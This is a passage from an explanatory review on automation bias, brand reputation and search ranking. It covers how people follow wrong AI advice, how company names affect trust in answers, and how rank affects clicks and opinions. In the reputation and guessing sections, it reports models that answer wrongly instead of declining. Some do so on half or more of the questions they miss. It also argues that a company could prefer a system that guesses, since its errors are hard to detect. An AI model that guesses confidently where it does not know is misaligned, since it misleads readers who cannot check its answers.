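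The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help the second group did not get rather than harm from being misled. In the puzzle experiment, accuracy was 39.5 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14.3 points lower than with no advice.

More experienced professionals seem to resist wrong advice better, though far from perfectly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

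Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors a model made on its own rather than planted ones. They had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer exam-style questions, then see an AI answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Because every doctor answered alone first, some of the changes may have come from having a second look at the question.

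When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors used the AI's advice selectively and did not show automation bias, which they think would have brought that figure close to zero. By that standard, Skitka's students, who resisted about a third of the wrong instructions, did not show automation bias either, though they clearly did. It makes more sense to treat automation bias as a matter of degree, and the doctors showed less of it than the students.

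People can also look at a machine's work without really checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some had run only generic checks that could not expose the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

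### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

In most of these experiments, errors were unrealistically frequent. Half of the assistant's answers in the puzzle experiment were wrong, and one group of doctors in Pakistan received wrong advice on half of their cases. By comparison, 9% of Google's summaries were wrong in the SimpleQA test.

This is a good objection to using the experiments to estimate total harm. If the assistant in the puzzle experiment had been right 91% of the time, and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles with it and 46% without it. On the same assumption, people would solve more puzzles with the assistant than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

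The usual reply is that rare errors are harder to notice because people who keep getting good answers stop checking. In the video experiment, people relied more on the assistant as the rounds went on. In the simulator experiment, the aid failed on only 12 of 100 events but still led students into many errors. Both results fit this explanation, but neither experiment compared frequent errors with rare ones on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from rarity.

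The reply also has a limit. In the puzzle experiment, people followed about 40 wrong answers for every 100 times they consulted the assistant. If only nine of those 100 answers had been wrong, people could have followed at most nine. When errors are rarer, readers may be more likely to miss each one, but there are fewer errors to miss. The higher chance of missing an error matters most where a single one could do serious harm, as with a drug dose.

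Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer, and some of it is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong.

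The objection is also weaker for omissions, which are not rare. Agnoli and colleagues gave Google's health summaries an average of 21.6% for completeness. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, but they still missed events the aid didn't announce about 14 times as often with the aid as without it. A person reading a health summary has no such gauge and would have to open other pages to find out that anything was missing.

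## The same answer under different company names

Students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the wrong instructions from an unbranded aid. People who read an answer from Google already have an opinion of the company, which could make the same false sentence either more or less convincing. Several teams have tested this, more or less directly, by putting different names on the same content. The names affected people's opinions of a source more consistently than their use of its answers, and the evidence for the most striking result is weaker than it first appears.

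### Why a name might matter

Source credibility is how believable people find a speaker. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) divides it into competence, or knowing the subject, and benevolence, or good faith, which includes being unbiased and telling the whole story. People can believe a company has one without the other. In *Brand and its Effect on User Perception of Search Engine Performance* (Jansen, Zhang and Schultz, 2009), students looking for information about camping in Mexico dismissed links to Amazon and eBay, although these led to travel books and camping equipment. One student explained that Amazon "is trying to sell things".

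Familiarity can increase trust even without any opinion about competence or motives. In an experiment described in Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, people trusted a virtual agent more, and thought it more knowledgeable, if it looked and sounded like someone they knew, even though an unfamiliar agent gave the same information. Jansen and colleagues cite a similar study in which children preferred the taste of milk and carrots with McDonald's branding to that of the same foods without it.

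Popularity is a better reason for trust than familiarity alone, because many people have at least tried a popular product and kept using it. In earlier surveys by Jansen's team, nearly 14% of people gave popularity as a reason for their choice of search engine. But popularity is weak evidence of accuracy if most users never discover the errors.

Reputation can also carry over from one product to another. Companies count on this when they put an established name on something new, which marketers call brand extension. Trusting the new product because of the old one is reasonable if the same skills go into both, but ranking pages and writing answers take different skills. A reputation can also be wrong. One student in the 2009 study said he never used AOL's search engine because he considered it inferior to the others, although AOL got its search results from Google at the time.

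### Identical search results under four names

In autumn 2006 Jansen and colleagues recruited 32 students aged 18 to 25 at an American university. The researchers ran four searches on Google and removed everything in the results that identified Google. They then put the same results under the logos and search boxes of Google, Yahoo, MSN and AI2RS, an unknown engine from their own laboratory.

Each student did all four searches and saw a different company name on each, so about eight students saw any given combination. They thought aloud as they searched and later rated the links they had not already judged. The possible ratings were relevant, somewhat relevant and not relevant.

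*Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results* (Jansen, Zhang and Zhang, 2007) reported a 25% gap between the best-rated company name and the worst. The rating scale runs from 0, where students judged every result irrelevant, to 1, where they judged every result relevant.

| Search | Yahoo | Google | MSN | AI2RS (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping in Mexico | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
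| Laser tattoo removal | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Manufactured homes | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Techno music | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The 25% is a share of the overall average. Yahoo scored 15.3% above that average and the unknown engine 10.3% below it.

The individual searches do not show a consistent advantage for trusted names. Google scored higher than the unknown engine only on manufactured homes and lower on the other three searches. Without manufactured homes, Google would have had the lowest average of the four engines, even though 31 of the 32 students said they often used it. The unknown engine had the highest score on tattoo removal, the one medical search. Each figure comes from about eight students, so a few generous or harsh raters could easily produce differences like these.

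Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2008), in *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*, repeated the 25% figure, but they found no significant difference between the names in their own statistical test. A different analysis in the 2009 article came closer to significance, with a p-value of 0.071. If names had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. In that analysis, Google scored 0.46, Yahoo and the unknown engine both scored 0.44, and MSN scored 0.39. The name had no significant effect on ratings of the unsponsored links or of the web pages they led to.

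The evidence that names affected behaviour is a little better. According to the 2009 article, the name significantly affected how many links students opened (p = 0.045), and they opened the most under Yahoo's. But the article is inconsistent about which name got the fewest clicks, which is MSN in one table and the unknown engine in another. Four students switched away from the unknown engine, compared with one or two for each of the famous names.

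Jansen and colleagues suggest that Yahoo did well because its e-mail, news and entertainment services were popular, which would mean that their reputation carried over to its search engine. They also conclude that people defer to the best-known engines and choose more carefully on the others. If so, a famous name would make readers more willing to accept both good and bad results, and worse at telling them apart.

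The evidence that students choose more carefully on an unfamiliar search engine is mixed. The links they examined had an average relevance of 0.71 under MSN's name, 0.69 under Google's, 0.67 under Yahoo's and 0.64 under the unknown engine's. More careful choices should have raised the unknown engine's score, but it was the lowest.

Even a clear effect on these relevance ratings would not show that names make people believe errors, because a page about tattoo removal can be highly relevant and still wrong, and the researchers planted no false information. A search company also vouches only for its selection of other people's pages, whereas a company that puts its name on an AI summary vouches for the sentences themselves.

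### Labels on AI systems

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether a label changes how much an AI system can persuade people. In April 2026, 403 Americans debated a chatbot for three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid, and the chatbot argued against each person's initial position. The chatbot was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, but some participants read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company.

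Before the debate, participants rated the American system about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for good faith, but rated the two systems equally for competence. The label made no detectable difference to the debate. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale, and the rise was similar under both names. Participants conceded points at about the same rate under both, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin. People with a defensive belief in their own nation's greatness changed their minds less than others, whichever label they saw.

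A study can miss a difference just because it was too small, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a difference of a given size. They ruled out anything larger than 0.28 standard deviations (roughly five points on the scale, or half the average shift), but a smaller effect remains possible. Inattention does not explain the result, because the researchers excluded people who could not remember the system's name and country.

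Liu and colleagues suggest that participants treated the chatbot as a tool, so doubts about its good faith mattered little as long as it seemed competent. If so, a company name that changed people's view of a system's competence might have more effect than a nationality does. The experiment could not test this because both companies were invented and had no reputation of their own. The debates also had no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a label makes people accept errors.

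Landrum and colleagues tested a situation closer to reading an AI answer. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 American adults written conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Participants read that the advice came from a registered nurse answering through an online patient portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The last two rows of the table combine a case about diet and cholesterol with one about chest discomfort.

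| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Good faith of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take the advice (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

Participants rated the human nurse higher than the AI nurse, but the gap was smaller on questions closer to action. It was 13% of the scale's range for the nurse's competence, 10% for the credibility of the advice and 5% for whether the patient should take it. Asking only about the source would have overstated the label's effect. Even the last question was about a fictional patient, and people might answer differently about their own chest pain.

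Part of the human nurse's lead may come from the label "AI" alone. For company names, the more useful comparison is between ChatGPT, one of the best-known AI products, and the AI nurse, which the researchers made up. Participants rated the two almost identically, but they also read that the AI nurse specialised in health care and that ChatGPT did not. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's fame may have made up for its lack of specialisation. The experiment cannot show whether fame and specialisation cancelled each other out or neither had an effect.

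The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that fitted common sense, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort. Others read surprising but accurate advice, such as managing acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Common-sense advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12, and this gap did not depend significantly on who gave the advice.

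All the advice about diet and chest discomfort was sound, so people who doubted it were at risk of relying on it too little. Labelling the sound answers as a human nurse's raised their ratings, which would be a benefit if it also made people more likely to follow the advice. Landrum and colleagues did not test clearly wrong advice, where the same rise would be harmful.

A label may also affect different people in opposite ways. People who were more sceptical of medical care tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18) and the human nurse lower on good faith (r = −0.13). Both correlations are small and come from exploratory analyses. If they replicate, a hospital's name on an AI answer could make some readers trust it more and others less.

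### Trust in a company and trust in its answers

If a company's name makes its answers more believable, people who trust the company more should also trust its answers more. *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found such a link for Google but not for ChatGPT. In the study, 21 people, most aged 18 to 24, looked up three health questions with each system. They rated their trust in the information after each question and in the system after all three. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.61 for Google. For ChatGPT it was 0.28, which could easily be chance.

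The data are too thin to show that people judged Google's results by a reputation built up over years and that ChatGPT was too new to have one. A rough calculation suggests that, with 21 people, the two correlations would differ by this much about one time in five even if the true link were equally strong for both systems. People may also have thought better of Google because they had just found good results. Because participants typed their own queries and read whatever came back, the experiment did not separate the effect of the company's name from the effect of the answers.

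Studies disagree on which name people trust more, ChatGPT or Google. Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment rated ChatGPT's information 4.05 out of 5 and Google's 3.77, and they also rated ChatGPT higher as a system. In interviews, they said they liked ChatGPT's clear structure and direct answers, and many complained about the amount of commercial material on Google. In a larger survey experiment in *A new future of information retrieval?*, people saw Google as more reliable than ChatGPT but equally helpful.

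Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 University of Edinburgh students about several possible reasons for trusting ChatGPT. Students who thought it had expertise tended to trust it more, but their view of its reputation did not significantly predict their trust. This is only weak evidence against an effect of company names, because the survey covered a single famous product and could not show how much the students would have trusted the same answers from an unknown product.

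Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than other students did (3.43 vs. 2.85 out of 5). Using it may have built their trust, or students who already trusted it may have used it more.

Experience can correct a reputation when people notice errors. One postgraduate told Bouyzourn and Birch about starting to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looking up its references and finding that they did not exist. References are easy to check, but readers are less likely to discover that a health summary left out a symptom, so their experience with the summary may teach them little.

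### Famous names on wrong answers

None of these experiments put the names of rival AI companies on the same wrong answer, or compared a company with a hospital, a government department or a newspaper as the deployer. They therefore do not establish whether a trusted name increases over-reliance.

The lack of an effect in the debate experiment may not carry over to short factual answers. Participants exchanged several messages with the chatbot about a subject on which they already had a view, so they had plenty besides the company name to judge it by. Someone who reads a single sentence giving the year of a treaty has little else to go on, so the name could matter more.

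The missing experiment would show people right and wrong answers under randomly assigned company names, and it would not be hard to run. Suppose people accepted 60% of wrong answers under an unknown name and 70% under a famous one. If each person judged one wrong answer, researchers would need about 350 people per name to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The four-engine experiment had 32 people in total.

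News outlets usually appear in AI answers as cited sources, so a reader may see Google's name above an answer and a newspaper's name beside a sentence in it. The newspaper's reputation then adds credibility to wording that its journalists neither wrote nor checked. Xu and colleagues found that this wording sometimes contradicts the cited page.

Readers should therefore trust a newspaper's reporting somewhat less when it arrives through an AI system. Suppose a newspaper's claims are right 98% of the time and an AI system reports them faithfully 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, only about 88% of the claims will be both faithfully reported and right, though a few more might be right by luck. A reader who later discovers a mistake may also blame the newspaper for something it never published.

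### Whether companies with a name to lose are more careful

There is a respectable argument for trusting famous companies without checking their answers. A company that has spent years building its reputation has more to lose from a bad product than an unknown company does. Customers who cannot judge the product themselves can take that reputation as some assurance of quality, because the company would damage it by letting them down. On this view, someone who believes Google more readily than an unknown website is reasoning well, even if they have never tested either.

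The argument for trusting a well-known company is strongest when the concern is fraud. The owner of an anonymous website can publish invented medical advice, close the site and open another. Google cannot disappear like that, and it would lose a great deal if people caught it lying. However, most errors in AI answers are accidental, and the risk to a company's reputation prevents them only if it leads the company to find and fix them.

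For that to happen, errors have to become known. Individual readers are unlikely to catch them, since few follow the links. People misled by the assistant in the video experiment were about as confident as everyone else. Answers also change from one search to the next, so someone who notices a mistake may be unable to show it to anyone. Journalists and auditors do some of this checking for readers, as when The New York Times commissioned Oumi's accuracy test. But they are more likely to publicise a ridiculous answer than a sensible health summary that omits one symptom.

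Readers also have to hold the right company responsible for a wrong answer, but they may blame the cited site or AI in general. Courts can decide who is responsible when readers cannot, as in the German case against Google. Legal liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if its reputation doesn't suffer.

Finally, the company has to benefit from being careful. When an AI system admits that it does not know something, the user notices immediately and may go elsewhere. A plausible guess can hurt the company only if someone checks it. A company that wants to protect its reputation could therefore prefer a system that guesses, as long as wrong guesses are hard to detect.

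Google's improvement on Oumi's questions shows that a large company can quickly make its answers more accurate, but it doesn't show that Google did so out of concern for its reputation. Over the same months, the cited pages supported its answers less well, which a casual reader is less likely to notice.

The argument is also little help in choosing between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because all three have reputations to lose. If reputation ensured careful answers, their models' answers should be about equally careful.

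### What a name reveals about guessing

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess. It takes the questions a model didn't get right on a test called AA-Omniscience and counts how often the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

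These differences can matter a lot to a reader. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 20, it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer eight times. If the second guesses on 4%, it gives about one wrong answer and declines 19 times. The answers the first model gives are therefore right 87% of the time, compared with 99% for the second. In the drug dose example, the reader needed to be about 95% sure, so only the second model's answers would be safe to accept unchecked.

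The guessing rate differs from the error rate because it doesn't account for how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about three wrong answers, while one that answers 60 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about four.

Readers would struggle to infer any of this from the companies' names. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the firm's overall index but had the highest guessing rate of the four, so a reader who expected more capable models to guess less would be wrong about it. Readers who associate Anthropic with caution because it talks so much about safety might not expect its model to guess half the time.

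Someone who trusted Google because of its search engine would have picked the company with the lowest rates, but partly by luck, because ranking web pages well does not require a system to recognise when it should decline to answer. One of the two Google models also guesses nearly three times as often as the other.

Even readers who know these figures can't assume they apply to Google's search page. Schwartz reported that AI Mode now runs on a third model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In search, the model also writes from pages the software has just fetched, which may change how often it guesses. Google can replace the model again without changing the name readers see.

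Even a real difference in accuracy between companies would affect only some decisions about whether to check an answer. Suppose a reader knew that one company's answers were right 91% of the time and another's 85%. Both are accurate enough to accept unchecked in a pub quiz, but neither is accurate enough for a drug dose. The reader should treat the two companies differently only when a wrong answer would do between about six and ten times as much harm as a right one would do good.

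## Rank in search results compared with the reputation of the source

Jansen and colleagues put different company names on the same search results. Others have changed the order of the results instead, and some have varied both the order and the sources to see which matters more.

Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose items because of their position on the page. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski cite a 2014 estimate that the first result gets 31% of all clicks and the first five get more than two-thirds. Part of that lead is deserved, because search engines try to put the best results first.

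People look more at the top search results and also judge them more favorably. Researchers call the second effect trust bias. Someone who never scrolls down may still judge each result they see on its merits, but trust bias helps a poor result near the top even among people who have looked at better ones.

### Separating attention from trust

Companies train search engines partly on clicks, so they have to correct for position bias. Otherwise a result near the top would attract clicks because of its place and then keep its place because of the clicks. The basic model is:

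- P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(found relevant)

"Examined" means that a person looks at the result, and "relevant" means that it suits the search. In this model people click every relevant result they look at and no others, so rank matters only through attention. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, let people's judgement depend on rank as well:

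- P(found relevant) = aₖ × r + bₖ × (1 − r)

Here r is the chance that the result is relevant. A person who looks at the result at rank k clicks it with probability aₖ if it is relevant and bₖ if it is not. These probabilities correspond to H and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Trust bias makes bₖ higher near the top of the page. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes trust bias as people clicking against their own preferences because they trust the ranking system.

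An invented example shows how the two parts multiply:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person looks at the result | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance of clicking an irrelevant result after looking | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Overall chance of clicking an irrelevant result | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant result gets about 5.6 times as many clicks at rank 1. Attention accounts for a factor of 2.25 (0.9/0.4) and trust for a factor of 2.5 (0.5/0.2).

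Now suppose people click 95% of the relevant results they look at, whatever the rank. A relevant result then gets only 2.25 times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 3, so a high position helps irrelevant results more than relevant ones. Clicks at the top are also weaker evidence of relevance. If half of the results at each rank are relevant, 66% of the clicks at rank 1 go to relevant results, compared with 83% at rank 3.

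Agarwal and colleagues used millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive to estimate how rank affects clicks on relevant and irrelevant results. People were much more likely to click an irrelevant result when it was near the top, but rank made little difference to how often they clicked relevant ones. Allowing for trust also improved the model's click predictions, though the practical benefit was small. In a live test on Gmail, with about 100 million searches for each version, a ranking trained with the trust correction drew 0.33% more clicks than one trained with an existing method, while a ranking trained on the basic model drew 0.26% more.

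Click records alone can't fully separate attention from trust. If people looked at rank 3 twice as often but were half as likely to click whatever they saw there, the records would be the same. The records can show that irrelevant results gain more than relevant ones from a high position, which is the factor of 2.5 in the example, but not that the other factor of 2.25 comes from attention. The version of the model in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes each rank with two numbers that combine attention and trust.

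Lower results may also get few clicks because people have already found what they wanted, which would not require them to trust the ranking. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the ranking of a major search engine to test four explanations of position bias. In one of them, the cascade model, people read down from the top and stop at the first result that looks relevant. This model predicted clicks better than models in which attention depends on rank alone.

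### Watching people's eyes

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) used eye tracking to record which results American students looked at before clicking as they searched Google for the answers to ten questions. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole first page reversed. The students strongly favoured higher links, even when the extracts were less relevant. Those who saw the results in a worse order studied the page more carefully but were still less successful.

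Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) give detailed figures in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* for what was probably the same experiment, since the design was the same and the teams overlapped. They had usable recordings from 16 students, none of whom suspected that anyone had changed the results. Separate judges decided which extracts were more relevant. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked just one of the top two results.

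| Order | More relevant result | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students chose the more relevant result 34 times out of 36 when it came first and 9 times out of 24 when it came second, which suggests that position affected their choices.

Joachims and colleagues conclude that students had substantial trust in Google's ability to judge relevance. They reason that students looked at the top two results about equally often, so attention could not explain why they clicked the first more. But their recordings of an earlier group of 29 students weaken this argument. Before clicking the first result, those students had looked at the second only 57% of the time. The eye tracker missed some glances, but many students probably clicked the first result without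 comparing it with any other, as the cascade model predicts.

The judges also recorded only which extract was better, so the worse one may still have been good enough. Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) similarly object in *Patterns of Search Result Examination* that the experiment did not control how many of the results were relevant.

The reversed order gives clearer evidence that position matters. Students who saw the results in the normal order clicked at an average rank of 2.66, and those who saw them reversed clicked at an average rank of 4.03. If the second group had clicked the same pages as the first, their average rank would have been about 8.3.

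Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany in 2016 with 25 students, who saw prepared pages of results. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it was listed first, about 55% when it was second and about 50% when it was last. Students who saw the results in reverse order spent 37.6 seconds on the results page, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order.

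In this replication, position had more influence than relevance on where students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. In the analysis of where they looked, the F statistic, which is larger when a factor explains more of the variation, was 7.5 for position and 3.6 for relevance. In the analysis of clicks, it was 8.3 for position and 33.7 for relevance.

The replication can't establish that trust in Google had declined, although its title suggests that it had. Most of the German students were taking courses related to library and information management, so they may have been unusually good at searching. The students, rather than outside judges, also rated the relevance of the results after finishing each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement, since relevance depends on the person searching. However, students may have rated a result highly because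 they had already chosen it, which would make relevance look more important than it was.

Abualsaud and Smucker removed much of this ambiguity by putting one page that contained the answer among nine that were obviously irrelevant. They tested 24 students on computers and 11 on phones, and offered extra money for getting at least 10 of 12 answers right. Students who saw the useful result were very likely to click it, whatever its rank. Students who typed a new query instead had usually not looked far enough down the page to see it. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, also found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page.

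Together, these experiments suggest that attention explains most of the position bias when one result is clearly better than the rest. Trust in the ranking can matter more when several results look plausible, as they often do to someone who knows little about the subject.

### Rankings that favour one candidate

A ranking can also change opinions. Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Smithsonian Magazine's *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters* describes their invented search engine, Kadoodle, which more than 2,000 American volunteers used to decide how they would vote.

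In some of the experiments, the volunteers read real articles about the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. One group saw articles favourable to one candidate at the top of the search results, another saw articles favourable to the opponent, and a control group saw a mixture. The Stream's *Could Google Sway an Election?*, quoting an account in Wired, reports a 48% increase in support for the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson call this measure "vote manipulation power".

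The shift is the relative increase in the number of people who support a candidate after searching, so a 48% shift doesn't mean that 48% of voters changed their minds. If 50 out of 100 people support the candidate before searching and 74 do afterwards, support has risen by 24 percentage points, which is a 48% shift. A rise from 25 to 37 is also a 48% shift, but an increase of only 12 points.

Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections* reports that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. One of the experiments took place during India's 2014 national election, with eligible voters. The bias was also easy to hide. In the Australian example, the effect persisted when the researchers moved one article that did not fit the pattern into third or fourth place. The Journalist's Resource notes that the bias influenced even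 people who noticed it.

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) found the effect again in experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and found that alerts about the bias could reduce it. The basic finding is therefore fairly secure. Its implications for trust are less clear, because the ranking changed which articles people were likely to read. Someone who reads three favourable articles about a candidate has some reason to think better of that candidate. People could therefore have reached different conclusions because they read different articles, even if an article's position on the page did not affect how they judged it.

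Undecided voters who see one-sided rankings are also a special case. They have no firm view to defend, and those who knew least about the candidates were especially easy to influence. There is no correct vote to check their conclusions against. The articles near the top also supported one another, so reading a second or third did little to correct the first. Someone looking up a date is better off, because several correct pages may appear just below a wrong one at the top.

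Epstein (2016) argues in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* that Google has been determining the results of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments do not come close to showing this. Voters also hear from friends, parties and broadcasters, often for months, and many have made up their minds before they search. To estimate the effect on an election, researchers would also need to know how one-sided Google's real rankings were and how long the change in opinion lasted.

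### Reputable sources in low positions

Haas and Unkel ran two experiments that tested rank alongside signs of a good source. In one, 247 people did two research tasks using prepared search results. The researchers varied the rank of each result, the reputation of its source, the neutrality of its message and whether other people had recommended it. Rank significantly affected which results people selected. Of the other three cues, only reputation made a difference. What people already knew about the subject did not change which cues they preferred.

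In the other experiment, 222 university students had to research working conditions in South Asia. The search results came from news sites, company websites, research institutes and private blogs, and cited either a scientific study or a company spokesperson. Students rated results as much more credible when they came from reputable websites or cited a study. But rank was the main influence on which results they chose to read.

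This doesn't prove that rank has no effect on credibility. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) point out in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* that the students rated each result by itself, away from the results page. They could see its source but not its rank, so only the source could affect the rating.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues filled this gap with three experiments on a total of 3,196 Americans. Each person saw ten results for a question about Covid-19, in random order, and clicked the one they would use to answer it. The page then appeared again with one result highlighted, and the person rated how confident they were that that result was trustworthy. In the first experiment, people rated three results this way. On some pages, one of the top three results contained false information.

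The first two experiments used questions about the safety of vaccines for children. The second used the same extracts as the first but attached the names of websites that few people recognised. The third also used unfamiliar names, but with questions on which doctors disagreed.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source names | Original | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
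| Fall in the odds of a click per step down the page | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Effect of rank on trust in accurate results | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| Average trust in accurate results (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| Trust gap between accurate and false results | 1.70 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The odds of a click (the chance that a person clicks a result divided by the chance that they do not) fell by 16% with each step down the ranking, so the odds at rank 10 were about a fifth of those at rank 1. Rank had this effect even though the survey made everyone scroll to the bottom of the page. But people did not rate higher-ranked results as more trustworthy or more relevant than lower-ranked ones.

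Source names seem to have mattered more for trust than search rank. Trust in accurate extracts fell by 0.60 points when unfamiliar names replaced the original ones, which included established medical websites. The gap in trust between accurate and false results nearly halved, mostly because people trusted the accurate ones less. This suggests that familiar names had been helping people tell good information from bad. However, the comparison is imperfect because the experiments took place three months apart with different people, and the second asked about the trustworthiness of the source instead of the result.

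The finding about rank is stronger because the order of results was random within each experiment. This finding also casts doubt on the idea that people click high results because they have judged them more relevant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think convenience is a more likely explanation. However, people gave their ratings after clicking, when the survey had directed their attention to a particular result. A quick favourable impression could affect a click and then disappear once someone stops to think. The wider evidence is also mixed, as Schultheiß and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Westerwick in which rank did serve as a sign of credibility.

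Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked it. The researchers had chosen blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that Covid is a hoax, because people in earlier tests recognised them as false. The low click rate is reassuring about claims of that kind, but it is little evidence of how people would respond to a plausible error, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible article. The participants in the first experiment were also unlikely to believe false claims about vaccines, since 85% of them supported vaccination.

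The third experiment tested two warning banners at the top of the page. Google's own banner, which says that results are changing quickly, had no detectable effect on trust. The researchers' banner, which said that the reputations of the sources were unknown, lowered average trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, said that this banner reduced trust in accurate information but not in misinformation. The published version withdraws the claim about misinformation because too few people had rated the false results to detect a fall in trust.

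Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe the loss of trust in accurate results as a possible backfire. But the warning banner was correct, because the researchers had attached obscure websites to every result. The question also asked whether the information came from a trustworthy source, so people who lowered their ratings after learning that nobody knew the sources' reputations were answering sensibly. The warning would still do harm in practice if it led people to reject good medical advice.

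### Choosing a result and believing it

In these experiments, rank mainly affected which pages people chose to read, while the source had more effect on how credible they found them. People can click a link and read a page without accepting what it says, so the number who believe a false claim on the page depends on both how many people read it and what share of them accept it.

A false page can therefore mislead more people when it ranks higher, even if its readers are no more likely to believe it. Suppose 30% of the people who read the page believe it, regardless of its rank. If 40 out of 100 searchers open it when it ranks first, it misleads 12 of them. If only 10 open it when it ranks fifth, it misleads three. The page misleads four times as many people when it ranks first, but the over-reliance rate among readers is 30% in both cases, so a survey of readers would show no link between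 rank and trust.

Few people will see a reputable source that ranks ninth, however much they would have trusted it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues see less need to worry that a low rank will make people distrust an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That is a fair reading of their ratings, but a health agency's page can't correct people's mistakes if they don't open it.

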